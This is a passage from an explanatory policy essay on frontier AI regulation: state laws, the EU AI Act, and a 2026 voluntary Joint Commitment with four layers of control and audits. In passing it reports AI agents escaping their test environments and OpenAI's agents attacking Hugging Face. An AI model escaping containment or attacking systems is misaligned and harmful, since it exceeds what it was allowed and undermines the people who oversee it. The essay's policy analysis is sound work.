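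Illinois's SB 315 brought back the audit requirement that California had dropped. A few companies did regular external audits voluntarily, but most companies' frameworks had not promised them. This is the clearest case of a state law going beyond common industry practice.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Their developers must test for severe risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

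Most leading developers have signed a code of practice on how to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter resembles a company framework but adds outside evaluation of many models. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This promise is closer to a duty to stop than anything else in these rules, although the companies write their own criteria. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

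| Measure | What companies were already doing or promising | What went further |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | Safety tests | Telling the government about large training runs and test results |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | A written safety protocol | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, full shutdown, yearly audits, lawsuits by the state |
| SB 53 (California) | A published framework with thresholds, safeguards and security for model weights | A duty to follow it, incident reports to the state, protection for whistleblowers, fines |
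| RAISE Act (New York) | A published framework | Incident reports within 72 hours, an oversight office |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | External audits, at a few companies | Compulsory audits |
| EU rules | Testing, safeguards and a framework | Incident reports to a regulator, fines of up to 3% of revenue |

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly escaped their test environments, Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces most of the text, which describes four layers of control:

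1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
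4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The 2026 pledges add regular external audits and a board committee, but they omit much of the 2023 agreement, including the commitments to protect model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws and publish reports. None of the four layers requires a company to show an audit to the public or the government. Sanger writes that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The third layer requires only independent assessments, though Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised to embed such experts.

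The commitment contains no penalties. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that it is not legally binding and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding".

In 2023, the companies said they would keep their pledges until regulation replaced them. In 2026, they agreed only that "it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law at some point. The later text was less definite about regulation, even though companies by then had much more experience with safeguards and had reported much more serious failures. Zuckerberg did tell reporters that the agreement was "a start".

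The third layer could matter a great deal or very little. Writing in Fortune, Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) points out that the companies did not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an auditor independent or how to deal with conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree to a narrow review and get a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she would benefit from rules that favour qualified auditors. But she is right that the text sets no such rules, and customers could easily mistake a narrow audit for a general endorsement.

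Supporters and critics compared the agreement with different alternatives. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, called it "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". He may be right, but an international agreement was the hardest alternative to achieve. Sacks did not compare the commitment with a US law, which most critics wanted. Sanger makes that comparison, noting that pharmaceutical companies may not approve their own drugs and Boeing may not certify its own planes.

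Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren responded to the agreement by saying, "Self-regulation? That's a recipe for disaster." As a warning against relying on the companies alone, her comment has some support, since 16 companies could document only about half of what they had promised in 2023. Her comment does not address whether companies with four layers of control are safer than companies without them.

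### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the promises?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that public promises may have more force than they appear to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might be able to punish a company that announced these controls and then did not introduce them, an idea Cato credits to others. Cato likes combining flexible promises with a threat of enforcement, and it sees the companies' freedom to choose auditors without a government licence as an advantage.

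The argument works best for promises that are easy to check. If a company falsely claimed to have hired an external auditor, the FTC would have a simple case. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, and Cato itself asks who would decide what the word means. Enforcement would also give companies a reason to promise as little as possible, as Anthropic may have done when it wrote a thinner framework to comply with California's law.

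It is also unclear whether this FTC would want to enforce the voluntary promises. Asked about the agreement, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He did not mention the FTC. The FTC was also considering a policy that would weaken some binding rules. In July, it had voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

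Cato worries about too much enforcement as well as too little. Nobody has defined what the government may do to a company that falls short, and Cato cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how officials could abuse the lack of limits. The pledge would not cover a new company that never signed it. Courts might come to treat the four layers as the standard of care that any developer owes, but only after years of lawsuits.

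### Signs that the pledges held back laws

House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the September meeting. Common Dreams reports that he called for voluntary commitments while some members of Congress were introducing bills with mandatory safeguards. The speaker largely controls which bills the House votes on, so his preference counts for more than an ordinary member's. Trump also linked voluntary action to the question of legislation when he said that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and opposed new laws.

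This is consistent with displacement, but Johnson also gave other reasons. According to Duball, he said that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Neither Johnson nor Trump is known to have supported a strict law and then abandoned it because companies had made promises.

The administration was fighting AI laws long before the agreement. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how the White House opposed HB 286, a Republican bill in Utah that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White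 House told the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

The September agreement was signed seven months after the bill failed, so it cannot have caused that failure. The administration's dislike of regulation could explain both the bill's failure and the choice of a voluntary agreement. In that case, the agreement would be more a result of the lack of laws than a cause of it, although it could still help politicians defend doing nothing.

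People who want stronger rules do not always see voluntary ones as a threat. In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the order "an important step in the right direction" but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough. Supporters of partial safeguards hope that critics will respond this way, welcoming a measure while still asking for more.

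### Signs that they led to more

The best evidence of progress is in the states. SB 53 and the RAISE Act made voluntary practices compulsory, and SB 315 added audits that most companies had never promised. Attempts to stop states from regulating AI have repeatedly failed. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In 2026, the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

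OpenAI also changed its position. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in September 2026, less than three weeks before signing the Joint Commitment, it called for mandatory national safety rules. It would have had little reason to do this if it had expected voluntary promises to keep regulation away. OpenAI may have had commercial motives, since a national law could replace several state laws and bind its competitors. The attack by its own agents on Hugging Face two months earlier is also a more obvious reason for the change than its 2023 pledges.

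Congress also kept working on bills after the agreement. Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026) describes it in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a plan for audits and transparency reports, drawn from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The broader draft, from June, would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

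In its original form, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risk, external audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A modest federal law could therefore have blocked stronger state laws, which no voluntary pledge can do. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the three-year ban in the broader draft. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version under which more protective state laws would survive.

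### Why the order of events cannot prove cause

Nobody can observe what American politicians would have done if the companies had promised nothing. Europe, where the EU passed a law while Congress relied on pledges, is a weak comparison because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House pledges, and works under very different political conditions. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy openly proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct for the most general models, instead of detailed legal requirements, but the attempt failed.

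The same events may also have caused both the pledges and the laws. Public alarm about AI rose in 2023 and again after the incidents of 2026, and both politicians and companies reacted. Companies may also make pledges because they expect a law, as chemical companies reduced their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew. A pledge that comes shortly before a law may therefore not have helped cause it.

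The laws' contents are easier to trace than the reasons they passed. SB 53's main requirement, a published framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, was not among the eight pledges of 2023. It resembles the frameworks that Anthropic and others began publishing on their own. Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano had hoped that lawmakers would learn from voluntary policies what to require, and this resemblance supports that hope. The White House pledges seem to have had less influence.

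Legislators removed the audits from drafts of SB 53 and the ban on unreasonably risky releases from drafts of the RAISE Act, but kept the duty to publish a framework in both. They mostly removed requirements that companies had not already accepted, which is the strongest evidence of entrenchment in American AI law so far. This evidence is not conclusive, because those requirements were also the most burdensome, and companies would have fought them even if voluntary frameworks had never existed. SB 315 also shows that a requirement can return after one state has dropped it.

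The record therefore counts against the simplest version of the displacement argument, that politicians will stop legislating once companies have made promises. It fits much better with the fear that company practice will limit what legislators ask for. Clearer evidence of such a limit would be a legislator who dropped support for a strict bill once the companies signed a pledge, or lobbyists who cited the pledge in letters as a reason to remove a particular clause.

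### Washington in December 2026

On 3 December, the administration met the signatories and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will "aim" to have their board committees meet. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but the White House statement, as CNA reported it, named no auditors and set no rules about who could be one. Anthropic already had METR and Accenture evaluating its work, and critics have questioned the independence of both.

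Voluntary measures are still increasing. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named for his preferred term for AI, to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

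The chances of a federal law have probably improved, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Trahan may go ahead with her new version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would also require companies to disclose how far AI systems are building new models with little human involvement, and to have that work audited.

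The Democrats' majorities will not be enough to pass legislation if Trump keeps opposing it. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

On 1 December, a technology lobbyist, a privacy campaigner and the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia spoke on a panel in Washington. None of them expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia wrote the bill that the White House had opposed in February, and he plans to reintroduce it. He says that Utah's legislators are considering compulsory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

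The Joint Commitment could do more to displace a law in 2027 than it did in 2026, because a strong law has a better chance of passing in 2027. The Republicans with the deciding votes could argue that a law is unnecessary because companies already have auditors and board committees. They could also argue that a law is easier to support because it would only require what the companies have already agreed to do. If the FRONTIER Act reaches a vote, the reasons they give will be better evidence of whether voluntary commitments displace laws than anything that has happened since 2023.
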